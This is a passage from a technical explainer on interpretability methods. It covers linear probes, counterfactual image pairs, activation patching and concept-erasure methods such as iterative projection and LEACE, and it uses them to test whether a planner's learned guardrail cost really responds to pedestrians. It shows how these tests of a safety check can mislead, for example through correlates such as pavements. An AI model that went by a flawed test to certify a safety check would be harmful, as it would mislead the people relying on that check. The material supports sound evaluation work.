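$$(1+\sigma^2)\,w_P + \rho\, w_C = 1, \qquad \rho\, w_P + w_C = \rho$$

Their solution is

$$w_P = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1-\rho^2+\sigma^2}, \qquad w_C = \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{1-\rho^2+\sigma^2}$$

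With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the weights are $0.19/1.19 \approx 0.16$ for the person and $0.9/1.19 \approx 0.76$ for the pavement. When the two agree, the probe's output is near $+0.92$ or $-0.92$ and has the right sign. When a person is standing where there is no pavement, the output averages $0.16 - 0.76 = -0.60$ and is positive only if the noise is more than 3.7 standard deviations above its mean. The probe therefore misses such a person about 9,999 times in 10,000. It is still right on 95% of the images, because the person and pavement signals disagree in only 5% of them.

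The latent contains enough information about the person for the sign of its first entry alone to be accurate 84% of the time, with or without a pavement. But the presence of a pavement is accurate 95% of the time, so the probe relies on that. More training images of the same kind wouldn't change this, since the weights above are already the best for unlimited data. A different loss helps somewhat. Logistic regression, which researchers often use for yes-or-no features, would reach 96% accuracy on this latent, but would still be wrong in about two thirds of the cases where the pavement and the person don't match.

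The probe's weights depend on how clearly the latent represents the person. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the weights become 0.95 and about 0.05, and the probe is essentially always right, even where the two features disagree. At $\sigma^2 \approx 0.21$, the weights are equal and the probe gets only half of the disagreements right, although the sign of the person entry alone would be right 98.5% of the time. So a probe can rely heavily on a correlate even when the latent represents the feature itself quite well.

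A guardrail cost that learned from the same images by the same method would have the same weights. It would use the person's presence, but weakly: adding a person would raise its output by 0.32, and adding a pavement would raise it by 1.51. (Deleting the probe's direction from the latent to see whether a cost depends on people would, for the same reason, mostly delete the pavement.)

Choosing the images can remove the correlation. If a person appears in half of the scenes with a pavement and half of the scenes without a pavement, then $\rho = 0$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the weights become 0.5 and 0. The new probe scores 84% everywhere, so it loses 11 points on ordinary images and gains 84 on the disagreements. Zhou and colleagues found the same trade-off when they swapped backgrounds.

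### Images that differ only in the pedestrian

The cleanest way to get such a set of images is to make counterfactual pairs. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) did this in CARLA, a driving simulator, for *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*. One pair of image sets differed only in whether a pedestrian was on the road ahead, and another only in whether a traffic barrel was. Other sets varied the number of pedestrians or barrels, the side of the road a pedestrian was on, which of a truck's blinkers was lit, and the direction a pedestrian or bicycle was heading. They made 500 images for each value of each feature at each distance, from 5 to 50 metres.

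Theodoridis and colleagues showed the images to six small vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. Each has a vision encoder, a language model, and a projector that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can take in. Two of the six were versions of the same model, and one, DriveFusionQA, had extra training on driving. They trained linear probes at every layer and, for most features, tested them on a simulated town absent from the probes' training data.

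The probes decoded pedestrians within 20 metres almost perfectly by the middle-to-late layers of the vision encoders in all six models. They did worse from 30 to 50 metres, and their performance dropped at a shorter distance for barrels, which are smaller than pedestrians. At 30 metres, a pedestrian's bounding box measures 49 by 92 pixels in a 1920 by 1080 image, or about 0.2% of its area.

Theodoridis and colleagues attribute most of this fading to the vision encoders. But their encoder probes averaged over all patches, so they had the same weakness as the linear probe in the 196-patch example. Their results suggest this mattered. In Ovis2.5, the probes' accuracy on pedestrians at 50 metres, corrected for guessing, rose by 32% between the first and last layers of the language model. The language model gets the picture only through the encoder, so the extra information must already have been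 in the patches.

Correlates should also become more useful as predictors with distance. A person who fills fewer pixels gives a weaker signal, which means a larger $\sigma^2$ in the two-feature example, while the pavement and the crossing remain just as visible. A probe or a cost head trained on ordinary street recordings could therefore detect nearby pedestrians from their own pixels and distant ones from the street around them.

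### Models that encode the answer and get it wrong

Theodoridis and colleagues also asked the models about the same images. They call a wrong answer a perceptual failure if a linear probe on the model's last layer also fails, and a cognitive failure if the probe succeeds. The table gives some of their results at the shortest distance, which is 10 metres for the side of the road and 5 metres for the rest.

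| Question | Model | Model's answers correct (%) | Probe correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a pedestrian ahead? | DriveFusionQA | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Is there a pedestrian ahead? | VST-RL | 91.0 | 99.9 |
| Is there a pedestrian ahead? | InternVL3.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 |
| On which side of the road is the pedestrian walking? | DriveFusionQA | 63.0 | 99.0 |
| Which of the truck's blinkers is on? | Ovis2.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
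| Which of the truck's blinkers is on? | InternVL3.5 | 50.0 | 99.9 |
| In which direction is the pedestrian walking? | Ovis2.5 | 50.0 | 64.9 |

The most extreme case is InternVL3.5 on the blinkers. The probe could read the right answer almost every time from the last layer, using the same vector that the model uses to choose its next word, yet the model's own answers were no better than chance. Neither the model nor the probe did well on the pedestrian's walking direction, which makes it a perceptual failure, though "perceptual" may be too strong. In two of the models, a probe that kept the left and right halves of the image separate could partly recover the direction from the middle of the vision encoder, so the information was probably lost after that point.

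For presence, the gaps are smaller and rest on about 100 test images per model, so the difference between 87.0% and 94.8% is roughly eight images. Some cognitive failures may also come from the choice of words. The researchers found that a model's probability for "no" could be split among variants such as "none" and "neither", making "yes" the most likely answer. But this did not explain InternVL3.5's failures on blinkers.

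A model can also use a feature for one output and not for another. Theodoridis and colleagues asked models to describe a scene with a pedestrian while pushing their internal state along the probe's direction towards "no person". The pedestrian disappeared from the description in at least 94% of usable cases for every model. This measure is generous, because they tried several strengths of push on each image and counted a success if any of them worked. Still, VST-RL's descriptions changed every time, but it answered the direct question about pedestrians wrongly in 9% of images. Evidence that a planner's latent affects one output, such as a caption or the task cost, is therefore weak evidence that it affects the guardrail cost.

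### What matched images rule out

Matched images show the same street, weather, buildings and pavement with and without the pedestrian, so a probe trained on them can't gain anything by relying on the surroundings. Testing in a new town also rules out success from memorising streets. Accuracy under these conditions is much stronger evidence that the latent contains information about the pedestrian than accuracy on ordinary recordings. The probes also worked reasonably well outside the simulator. The presence probes were right on 81.5% to 97.6% of 168 real street photographs with pedestrians at about 5 metres, depending on the model. There was no such check for distant pedestrians.

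Training a new probe on matched images tests whether the latent represents the person, while running an existing probe on them tests whether that probe uses this information. In the two-feature example with $\sigma^2 = 1$, a new probe trained on matched pairs scores 84%, which shows that the latent represents the person. The old probe, trained on ordinary images, gives the same output for both images of nearly every pair and scores 50%, which shows that it was relying on the pavement. A guardrail cost learned from ordinary recordings could have the same flaw, so its developers need to test it on the matched pairs without retraining it, just as researchers can test a whole planner by removing pedestrians from its input.

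Matched images test only the combinations they include. If every pair shows an ordinary street, a probe or a cost could pass on all of them and still miss a person on a motorway. The results of *ContextShift* suggest that detection can depend on this sort of combination.

A probe that detects a pedestrian may be responding to things that arrive with the person, such as a shadow, some vertical edges or an obstacle in the road. Theodoridis and colleagues found that the probe directions for pedestrians and barrels were more alike than those for unrelated features, though much less so in InternVL3.5 than in the other models. They take this as a sign that the probes found a general concept of presence, which is some reassurance that the probes didn't just learn quirks of one image set. But a guardrail cost that used only this shared part would treat a child in the road like a barrel. A third version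 of each scene, with a barrel of about the same size in the pedestrian's place, would show how much of the response is to the person.

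## A counting network in which decoding and use come apart

Matched images can show that adding a pedestrian changes a network's output, but not which of the network's internal vectors carry the change. Researchers can find those vectors by editing them while the network runs. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this in an image network that counts shapes, and also trained linear probes on the same vectors. The two methods often disagreed. Probes could decode information from some vectors that had little effect on the output when edited, and decoded little from others that had a large effect.

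### Patch tokens and the summary token

The network is a vision transformer, the same general type as the V-JEPA encoders. Researchers call its patch vectors tokens. The network also has one token that belongs to no patch, the CLS ("classification") token, which *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes as encoding global information about the image. In each of the 12 layers, attention lets every token take in information from the others, and a small network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, a classifier predicts the count from the CLS token alone.

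Huang and Chang took a network trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further to count from 1 to 10. Their images contain black squares that fill one patch and black rectangles that fill three patches in a row, so every patch is entirely black or entirely empty. They made 100 images for each count and kept a quarter of them for testing. After training, the network gave the correct count for every test image.

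### Copying tokens from one run into another

Activation patching means copying part of a network's internal state from one run into another. Take a source image $s$ and a target image $t$, run the network on both, and let $h^{l}_{s,i}$ and $h^{l}_{t,i}$ be the vectors for token $i$ at layer $l$. Then run the target image again, but replace a chosen set $P$ of tokens at that layer:

$$\tilde{h}^{l}_{t,i} = \begin{cases} h^{l}_{s,i} & \text{if } i \in P \\ h^{l}_{t,i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

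The remaining layers run as usual from $\tilde{h}^{l}_{t}$. If the output moves from the target's count towards the source's, the tokens copied at that depth influence the output.

In the main example, one image contains a square and a rectangle, and the other contains only the square, in the same place. Huang and Chang tried six kinds of copy, one layer at a time, and measured the gap between the network's scores for "2" and "1".

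| Tokens copied | From | Into | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rectangle | Two objects | One object | 1 becomes 2, in early layers only |
| The empty patches where the rectangle was | One object | Two objects | 2 becomes 1, in early layers only |
| The square | Two objects | One object | 1 becomes 2, in middle layers |
| The square | One object | Two objects | 2 becomes 1, in middle layers |
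| CLS | Two objects | One object | 1 becomes 2, in final layers only |
| CLS | One object | Two objects | 2 becomes 1, in final layers only |

The results for the rectangle are unsurprising. In the early layers, each token mostly describes its own patch, so copying the rectangle's tokens is much like drawing the rectangle into the image.

The results for the square are stranger, because both images contain the same square. Its token is identical in the two runs at the input, so copying it there would change nothing. By the middle layers, attention has added information about the rest of the image to this token, and copying it changes the count, even though the number of squares and rectangles among the tokens stays the same.

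The copied information is crude, though. When Huang and Chang copied a rectangle's tokens from an image of the rectangle and three squares into an image of the rectangle alone, the network's output was 2 at layers 6 to 8 (counting from 0) and 1 again from layer 9. Copying one square as well raised the output to 3 at layers 6 and 7. Copying the rectangle and any two squares never produced the full count of 4.

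### The two measurements at each depth

Huang and Chang took the CLS token, one random object token and one random background token from each image. For each kind of token at each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the count.

| Layers | Probe on an object token | Copying object tokens | Probe on the CLS token | Copying the CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Low accuracy | Changes the count if it adds or removes an object | Low accuracy | No change |
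| Middle | Rising, but still weak | Changes the count, even for an object in both images | Above 90% | No change |
| Final | Above 90% | No change | Above 90% | Changes the count |

Copying the CLS token in the middle layers or the object tokens in the final layers has no effect on the network's output, even though probes can decode the count there.

Part of the disagreement follows from the network's architecture. The classifier reads only the CLS token, so changing a patch token after the last layer cannot affect the answer, whatever the token contains. The result at layers 9 and 10 is more informative, because attention could still move information from the object tokens to the CLS token there but apparently no longer moves enough to affect the answer.

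The probe's weak accuracy in the middle layers is hard to compare with the effect of copying the square's token, because the probe had to distinguish ten counts, while copying only had to shift the answer between 1 and 2. If the token encoded the difference between "one object" and "several" but not between six and seven, the probe would do badly, but copying the token would still change the answer. This fits the crude results with four objects. The probes were also trained on only about 750 images, with 768 numbers per token, so a shortage of data may explain some of the weak accuracy.

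The CLS token in the middle layers is the clearest case. A linear probe predicts the count from it more than 90% of the time, and many later layers could still use it. Huang and Chang also copied it in both directions between a one-object image and a two-object image. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the two directions test different things. Copying the CLS token from the two-object image tests whether it is sufficient to produce a 2, and copying it from the one-object image tests whether the original was necessary to keep the 2. Neither copy changed the answer, although the first would have if either the CLS token or the patch tokens could produce a 2 alone, and the second would have if the network needed both.

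### Information still being written, or already read

Huang and Chang suggest an explanation based on when attention moves the count between tokens. In the middle layers, attention still carries information from the object tokens, so changing them changes the answer. It also still writes to the CLS token, so whatever a researcher copies there is outweighed by what arrives later from the patches. By the final layers, the CLS token has settled, and the object tokens contain an accurate count that the network no longer uses.

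They call this interpretation preliminary, and their experiments don't test it directly. Path patching, a variant that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, could do so. It lets the copied vector affect only one chosen later component, so it could show whether the CLS token gets the count directly from the object tokens or through other tokens.

The final background tokens in the counting network also predict the count well, although their patches are empty. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) provides some independent evidence of a similar effect in a network trained to classify photographs. Many background tokens were closely related to the CLS token, but blanking out their patches barely affected accuracy. The researchers infer that information about the object had spread into the background tokens.

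The counting experiment is small, with one network, one synthetic task, and 20 pairs of images. Copying a token also transfers everything in it, so the square's token may carry information that there is a rectangle elsewhere in the image, rather than a count. Removing one feature instead of swapping the whole token could help to distinguish the two. Mixing tokens from two runs may also create a state unlike any that a real image produces. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found tentative evidence that some ways of altering the input push a model into such unusual states, and suspected that this makes the conclusions unreliable.

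### Counting in larger models

At least one part of the pattern also appears in much larger models. In *Getting to the Point*, Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026) studied four vision-language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 5,184 pairs of images that showed the same kind of object in different numbers. They replaced all the image tokens at one layer with those from the other image. The models almost never kept their original answer when the tokens were replaced in the early and middle layers, but nearly always did when they were replaced in the last layers, because the text tokens already contained the information needed for the answer. In one of the models, the change came around layers 18 to 22.

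A network can also use a feature over one range of inputs and fail to use it properly over another. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count up to 49 black stones in images of Go boards. The model also learned to count up to 99 characters in text, so it had the words for larger numbers. A linear probe identified which image tokens contained a black stone. When the researchers masked between one and five of those tokens, the model's count fell by exactly that number, so it was using those tokens within the training range.

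With 50 stones or more, the same probe still gave the right total, but the model's accuracy dropped from 100% to 0%. The model often answered 49, or a small number such as 5 or 6. But it could still judge whether an image and a text contained equal numbers, with more than 70% accuracy over much of this range. Similarly, a guardrail cost could respond correctly to one or two people but fail in a crowd, even if a probe could still detect everyone there.

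### Two states that a probe reads equally well

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* gives a sharper comparison because the network it studies has two internal states that probes read almost equally well. The network has 27 million parameters and solves puzzles over 16 steps, numbered from 0. It updates its low-level state more often than its high-level state. Linear probes trained to detect whether a Sudoku cell's digit broke the rule for its row were 88.3% accurate on the final high-level state and 88.2% accurate on the low-level one.

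The researchers then replaced one state with the corresponding state from a different puzzle. At step 4, with most of the computation still to come, swapping the high-level state lowered the share of correct cells by 60.6 percentage points, from 78.3%, while swapping the low-level state lowered it by 2.3 points. In mazes, swapping the low-level state from step 4 onwards reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points, while swapping the high-level state had little effect until the last step. Probes had detected valid paths from both states with over 90% accuracy.

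These swaps are stronger evidence than the earlier deletion result. Deleting the probes' directions did about as much as deleting random ones, but the deleted information may still be available along other directions. For Sudoku, probes trained for the same target with different random seeds found different directions, with a typical cosine of about 0.7. Joseph and colleagues found that video encoders spread an object's direction of motion over dozens of dimensions. Shifting the latent along one probe direction left the decoded motion more than 80 degrees from the intended angle, while shifting it along all of them brought the motion within half a degree.

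Probe directions sometimes affect a model's output more than random directions do. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), removing random features changed 1% of a language model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that a truth probe weighted heavily, but that weren't among those the model's answer was most sensitive to, changed about 6%. Removing features that ranked highly on both measures changed up to 27%.

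### Where to measure a guardrail cost

The final object tokens in the counting network have no effect on the count because the classifier doesn't take them as input. But they could strongly affect a guardrail cost that took the whole grid of patch tokens as its input.

A probe in the wrong place can overstate or understate what a cost depends on. Suppose a guardrail cost read the final CLS token. A probe on the final object tokens would make the cost seem to depend on vectors that cannot affect it. A probe on the middle-layer object tokens would find little, although changing those tokens changes the CLS token in later layers. Both probes and interventions should therefore target the predicted latent that the cost head reads. No layers lie between that latent and the cost head, so replacing the whole latent with the one from a matched scene gives the effect on the cost directly, as $C(z')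 - C(z)$.

Swapping only the patches where the person stands is less reliable, because information about the person spreads to other patches. In the earlier example, the person covers 2 of 196 patches and raises one entry from 0 to 1 in each. Suppose attention has also raised that entry by 0.02 in each of the 194 background patches. The person's patches then add 2 to that entry's total over the grid, and the background adds 3.88. If the cost averages this entry over the grid, copying only the person's patches into the empty scene would produce about a third of the true change in the cost.

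Reading the cost head's weights can't replace intervening either. The closest existing analogue is a reward model, a language model whose last step is a weighted sum that scores an answer. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) split the scores of two reward models into the amounts that each of their 64 components added directly, then swapped each component's output between a better and a worse answer. Ranking the components by direct contribution and by the effect of the swap gave different results. The average rank correlation was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, though this rests on only three pairs of answers per model.

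In one case, the component that added the most to the score was in the last layer, and swapping it had almost no effect. Swapping a component in the first layer had the largest effect. Nadaf attributes this to other components compensating for late ones, but no component comes after this one to compensate for it. A simpler possibility is that it added about the same amount for both answers. A guardrail cost could likewise contain a large term that is the same whether or not a person is there.

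## Deleting a feature from the latent to see whether the output changes

To test one feature, researchers can delete it from the latent, run the rest of the network and see whether the output changes. Swapping a whole latent between two scenes, by contrast, shows the combined effect of everything that differs between them. Deletion requires a collection of latents with labels for the feature, but no second scene. It is hard to delete the feature completely without deleting anything else.

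### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, ran this test on BERT, a language model that predicts words from the words around them. They wanted to know whether BERT uses grammatical information, such as a word's part of speech, when it makes these predictions. They deleted the information with iterative nullspace projection, a method from *Null It Out* (2020). It starts by training a linear probe with weights $w$ to predict the feature, then subtracts from every latent its component along $w$:

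$$z' = z - \frac{w \cdot z}{|w|^2}\, w = P_w z, \qquad P_w = I - \frac{w w^\top}{|w|^2}$$

Now $w \cdot z' = 0$, so the probe gives the same output for every latent. But a new probe can often still predict the feature from another direction. The method trains another probe on the projected latents and projects again, repeating until a new probe does barely better than always guessing the most common answer. After $k$ rounds, the latent is $P_{w_k} \cdots P_{w_1} z$. If the feature has many classes, each round removes one direction per class.

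Removing hundreds of directions could damage any network, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives their results for BERT's last layer when the input includes the word to be predicted. Before any deletion, BERT got 94% of the words right.

| Deleted information | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before deletion (%) | Most common answer (%) | Words correct after deletion (%) | Words correct after random deletion (%) |
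|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is decodable but not used. A probe predicts them well, but deleting them makes BERT very slightly better at predicting words, though BERT may still have used them in earlier layers. Part of speech seems to matter, because deleting it does far more damage than deleting random directions. The result for grammatical role is weak evidence either way, because deleting it removes 738 of the latent's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions is nearly as harmful.

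Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy does not correlate with the effect of deletion. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and lost word accuracy, calculated from their table, is about −0.09. But it covers only six properties and uses raw accuracy, which makes named entities look the most decodable even though guessing already gets 86% of them right. Measuring each probe's accuracy above its own baseline gives a correlation of about 0.77. Ranking the properties by lost word accuracy also gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed. The phrase boundaries are therefore better evidence than the correlation that a successful probe doesn't imply the model uses the property.

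Deleting a feature can also change the output much more in some cases than it does on average. When BERT predicted hidden words, deleting the 12-class part of speech lowered its accuracy from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns, but from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the". Similarly, if a guardrail cost responds to people only when the arm is swinging, deleting people from the latents might barely change its average.

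### The smallest edit that defeats every linear probe

Belrose and colleagues, in *LEACE* (2023), found a way to delete much less. They proved that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess exactly when the average latent is the same for every value of the feature. It is therefore enough to make these averages equal, and their method, also called LEACE, does so with the smallest possible mean squared change to the latents. For a yes-or-no feature, let $\mu$ be the average latent, $c$ the covariance of each entry with the feature, and $w$ the weights of the least-squares probe. The edit is then

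$$z' = z - \frac{w \cdot (z - \mu)}{w \cdot c}\, c$$

The probe's output determines the size of the edit, as before, but the latent now moves along $c$, the direction in which latents with and without the feature differ on average. One such edit is enough to delete the feature. When Belrose and colleagues deleted part of speech from BERT one layer at a time, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of iterative projection removed 360. The choice of method also changed which layer's deletion did the most damage, from layer 11 with LEACE to layer 6 with iterative projection.

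*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the original experiments with both methods and with mean projection, which removes the direction between each class's average latent and the average of the rest. The table gives the percentage of words BERT still predicted correctly, with the random control in brackets.

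| Method | Grammatical role | Part of speech, 45 classes | Part of speech, 12 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With iterative projection, random deletion did more damage than the real deletion in two of the three cases, so those two experiments give no evidence that BERT uses the information. With the other two methods, the real deletion always did more damage than random deletion. Grammatical role therefore seems to matter, but BERT loses 7 points when it is deleted with LEACE and 85 when it is deleted with iterative projection. Most of the 85-point loss must come from other information that the projections removed.

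As a second control, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its output layer. If the deletion removed only grammatical role, this should repair the damage. Accuracy rose to about 97% after LEACE or mean projection, but only to 87% after iterative projection. (Retraining helps by itself, which is why 97% exceeds the original 94%.)

### Deleting the pavement along with the person

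Even the smallest deletion can remove the wrong thing if the feature has a correlate. In the earlier two-feature example, the latent was $(P + \varepsilon,\; C)$, where $P$ is the person, $\varepsilon$ is noise and $C$ is the pavement, and the least-squares probe for the person had weights of about $(0.16, 0.76)$. Suppose that the guardrail cost is simply the second entry, $C$. It responds to pavements and never to people, so a correct test should find that deleting the person changes nothing. But after projecting out the probe's direction, the cost becomes

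$$0.04\,C - 0.20\,(P + \varepsilon)$$

The deletion reduces both the cost's weight on the pavement and the squared length of its weights by about 96%. The cost then barely distinguishes streets with pavements from streets without them, so the test wrongly indicates that the cost was using the person. The deletion also makes the cost depend on the person when it didn't before, and adding a person now lowers the cost by 0.40.

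Neither control would reveal the mistake. In a latent with a thousand entries, deleting one random direction removes about 0.1% of the cost's squared weight on average, so the 96% looks highly specific. Giving the person label back and retraining the cost would also seem to repair the damage, because the label matches the pavement in 95% of images. LEACE causes a milder version of the same error, changing the cost to $0.19\,C - 0.17\,(P + \varepsilon)$.

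In this example, the probe relies on the pavement because the latent represents the person noisily. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can rely on a correlated feature even when the latent entries that encode the intended feature are enough for perfect accuracy. The proof concerns max-margin probes, which maximise the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest latents. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if trained long enough on data that a linear probe can separate perfectly.

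Four latents are enough to show how this happens. Let $(1, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ be scenes with a person and $(-1, -1)$ and $(-3, 1)$ scenes without one, where the second entry is again the pavement. The sign of the first entry is always right, and the nearest latents are at a distance of 1 from its boundary. Giving both entries equal weight is also always right and raises that distance to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so the max-margin probe relies on the pavement as much as on the person. This happens even though the pavement matches the person in only half of the scenes, because those are the two scenes nearest the first entry's boundary.

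Kumar and colleagues then tested the deletion on text classifiers that could not have learned to use the feature, because it had the same value in every training example. One classifier detected whether a sentence contained a number word, and the deleted feature was sentence length. Deleting length should have had no effect, but enough rounds of iterative projection reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. Another classifier judged whether one sentence contradicted another, and the deleted feature was the presence of negation words. Its accuracy also fell to chance whenever the data used for the deletion contained any correlation between negation and contradiction. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that both classifiers used the deleted feature.

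Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In one version of the number-word task, the two labels matched in 80% of examples. By the time accuracy started to drop, changing only a sentence's length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points. The deletion had made the classifier depend on length, just as it makes the pavement cost depend on people.

A better deletion method can't fully remove this problem, because the pavement predicts the person. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. It implies that, in this example, an edit that stops linear probes from detecting people on ordinary streets must either remove the linear signal for pavements or leave people decodable among streets of the same kind.

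LEACE had two effects in a test on chest X-rays, where most patients with a chest tube also have a collapsed lung. Each probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random image with the feature above a random image without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Deleting the tube also removed information about collapsed lungs, lowering a linear probe's score for them from 0.91 to 0.73. The deletion also left some information about the tube, which other probes could still detect with a score of 0.77 among patients with the same diagnosis.

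Their alternative deletes the difference between images with and without a tube separately within each diagnosis, and it kept the score for collapsed lungs at 0.87. In the street example, this deletion would correctly leave the pavement cost unchanged. But it needs labels for the correlate, so it protects only against correlates the developers have thought of. Training the probe on matched images would also work, but developers who have such images can run the guardrail cost on them and skip the deletion.

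### Copies that survive a linear deletion

The test can also fail in the opposite way, with the output staying the same even though the cost depends on the deleted feature. Suppose the first entry of a latent is 1 when a person is present and 0 otherwise. The second is the person's brightness against the background, which is −1 by day, when people look dark, +1 at night in the headlights, and 0 when nobody is there. If half of the images were taken at night, the second entry averages 0 with or without a person, so a linear probe can't use it and LEACE deletes only the first entry. A guardrail cost that squares the second entry still equals 1 whenever someone is there, so its output doesn't change, which wrongly suggests that the cost doesn't depend on whether a person is present.

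Real image latents contain a lot of information of this kind. He, Li and colleagues also used LEACE to delete attributes such as smiling from four encoders' latents of celebrity photographs. A linear probe on the data used for the deletion scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees, but small neural networks still scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on new photographs. A guardrail cost with hidden layers could use the same information.

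Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method could hide information from every nonlinear probe without destroying the latent, unless one knew in detail how the data arose. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports progress against particular probes. After its method deleted gender from short biographies, three kinds of nonlinear probe scored within about 3 points of always guessing the more common gender, and they could still identify the person's profession at least 73% of the time. But a stronger deletion makes the problem with correlates worse, because hiding the person from every probe on ordinary streets also requires deleting the pavement, which helps predict the person.

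### Latents that no scene would produce

Deleting a feature also creates a latent that may not correspond to any possible scene. If one direction perfectly encodes whether a person is present, projecting it out gives every latent the same value along that direction, for example halfway between "person" and "no person". The cost head never saw such values in training, so its output there may be meaningless.

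In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared deletions with edits that change a feature to its other value. BERT had to choose between a singular and a plural verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". An edit should change the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") in the latent without changing the number of the nearby noun ("keys"). They checked this with separate validation probes, trained on data in which the two numbers were independent.

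Completeness measures how fully the edit changed the intended feature. For an edit that changes the feature's value, completeness is $p$, the validation probe's probability for the new value after the edit. A deletion should leave the probe evenly split between the two values, so its completeness is $1 - 2|p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$, where $p$ is the probability of either value. Selectivity measures how well the edit preserved the other feature. If the probe's probability for that feature goes from $q$ to $q'$, selectivity is $1 - |q' - q| / \max(q, 1-q)$. Reliability is the harmonic mean of average completeness $C$ and average selectivity $S$, $2CS/(C+S)$, so an edit that does nothing can't score well merely by being selective. The table gives each method's results in the last layer at its most reliable setting.

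| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, changes the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, changes the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear, changes the value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear, changes the value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Iterative projection | Linear, deletes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
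| RLACE | Linear, deletes | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Edits that changed a feature's value were more reliable than edits that deleted the feature. AlterRep and iterative projection use the same probes, but AlterRep moves the latent across the probes' decision boundaries, while iterative projection removes the probes' directions from it. Nonlinear edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable from layer 10 onwards.

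The deletions scored low on completeness partly because of how Canby and colleagues measured it. They trained the validation probes only on unedited latents, so a probe may make a confident prediction from a strange latent that no longer contains the information. A new probe trained on the edited latents would be a fairer test of deletion. Canby and colleagues suspect that the strangeness of the latents explains the low scores, because every English noun has a grammatical number. A street without people is normal, however, so a guardrail test can aim for the latent of an empty street instead of one that contains no information about people. *LIBERTy* (2026) similarly restricts its use of LEACE to data on diseases, where a symptom can be absent.

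In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) try to keep deletions realistic. For each latent, they find its nearest neighbours among unedited latents and allow only edits along the directions in which those neighbours vary. Their method deleted features more thoroughly than earlier methods did for the same damage to other information. However, staying close to real latents doesn't separate a feature from its correlates, because people and pavements tend to vary together in real scenes.

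### Pushing along a direction and deleting it

Researchers can also push the latent along a direction instead of deleting it, as Bhardwaj and colleagues did with the robot's task progress. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if a push changes the output, this suggests the direction is sufficient to produce the change in that context, while if a deletion changes the output, this suggests the direction was necessary on the data tested. Both tests can still mislead when the direction is mixed. Pushing along $(0.16, 0.76)$ raises the pavement cost, so a researcher running both would wrongly conclude that the cost uses information about people.

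Later layers can undo either edit. In *Stories in Space* (2026), a push at one layer of a language model faded within a few layers and didn't change its behaviour, but pushes across a range of layers lasted to the output. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT's later layers could rebuild much of the part-of-speech information deleted from an early one. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), researchers therefore deleted a direction at all 80 layers of a language model. The direction could produce responses they call derails, and deleting it reduced derails from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. It therefore seems sufficient for derails but only partly necessary. In a planner, an edit to $z_0$ could likewise fade as the world model predicts later latents, which is another reason to edit the predicted latents themselves.

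*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that a single deletion can be a misleading test of whether a network needs a feature. Suppose a latent contains the same feature twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe uses the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can still predict $y$ perfectly. The network's output changes if it uses the first entry and stays the same if it uses the second. Either way, the feature is still in the latent, so the deletion doesn't show whether the network needs it.

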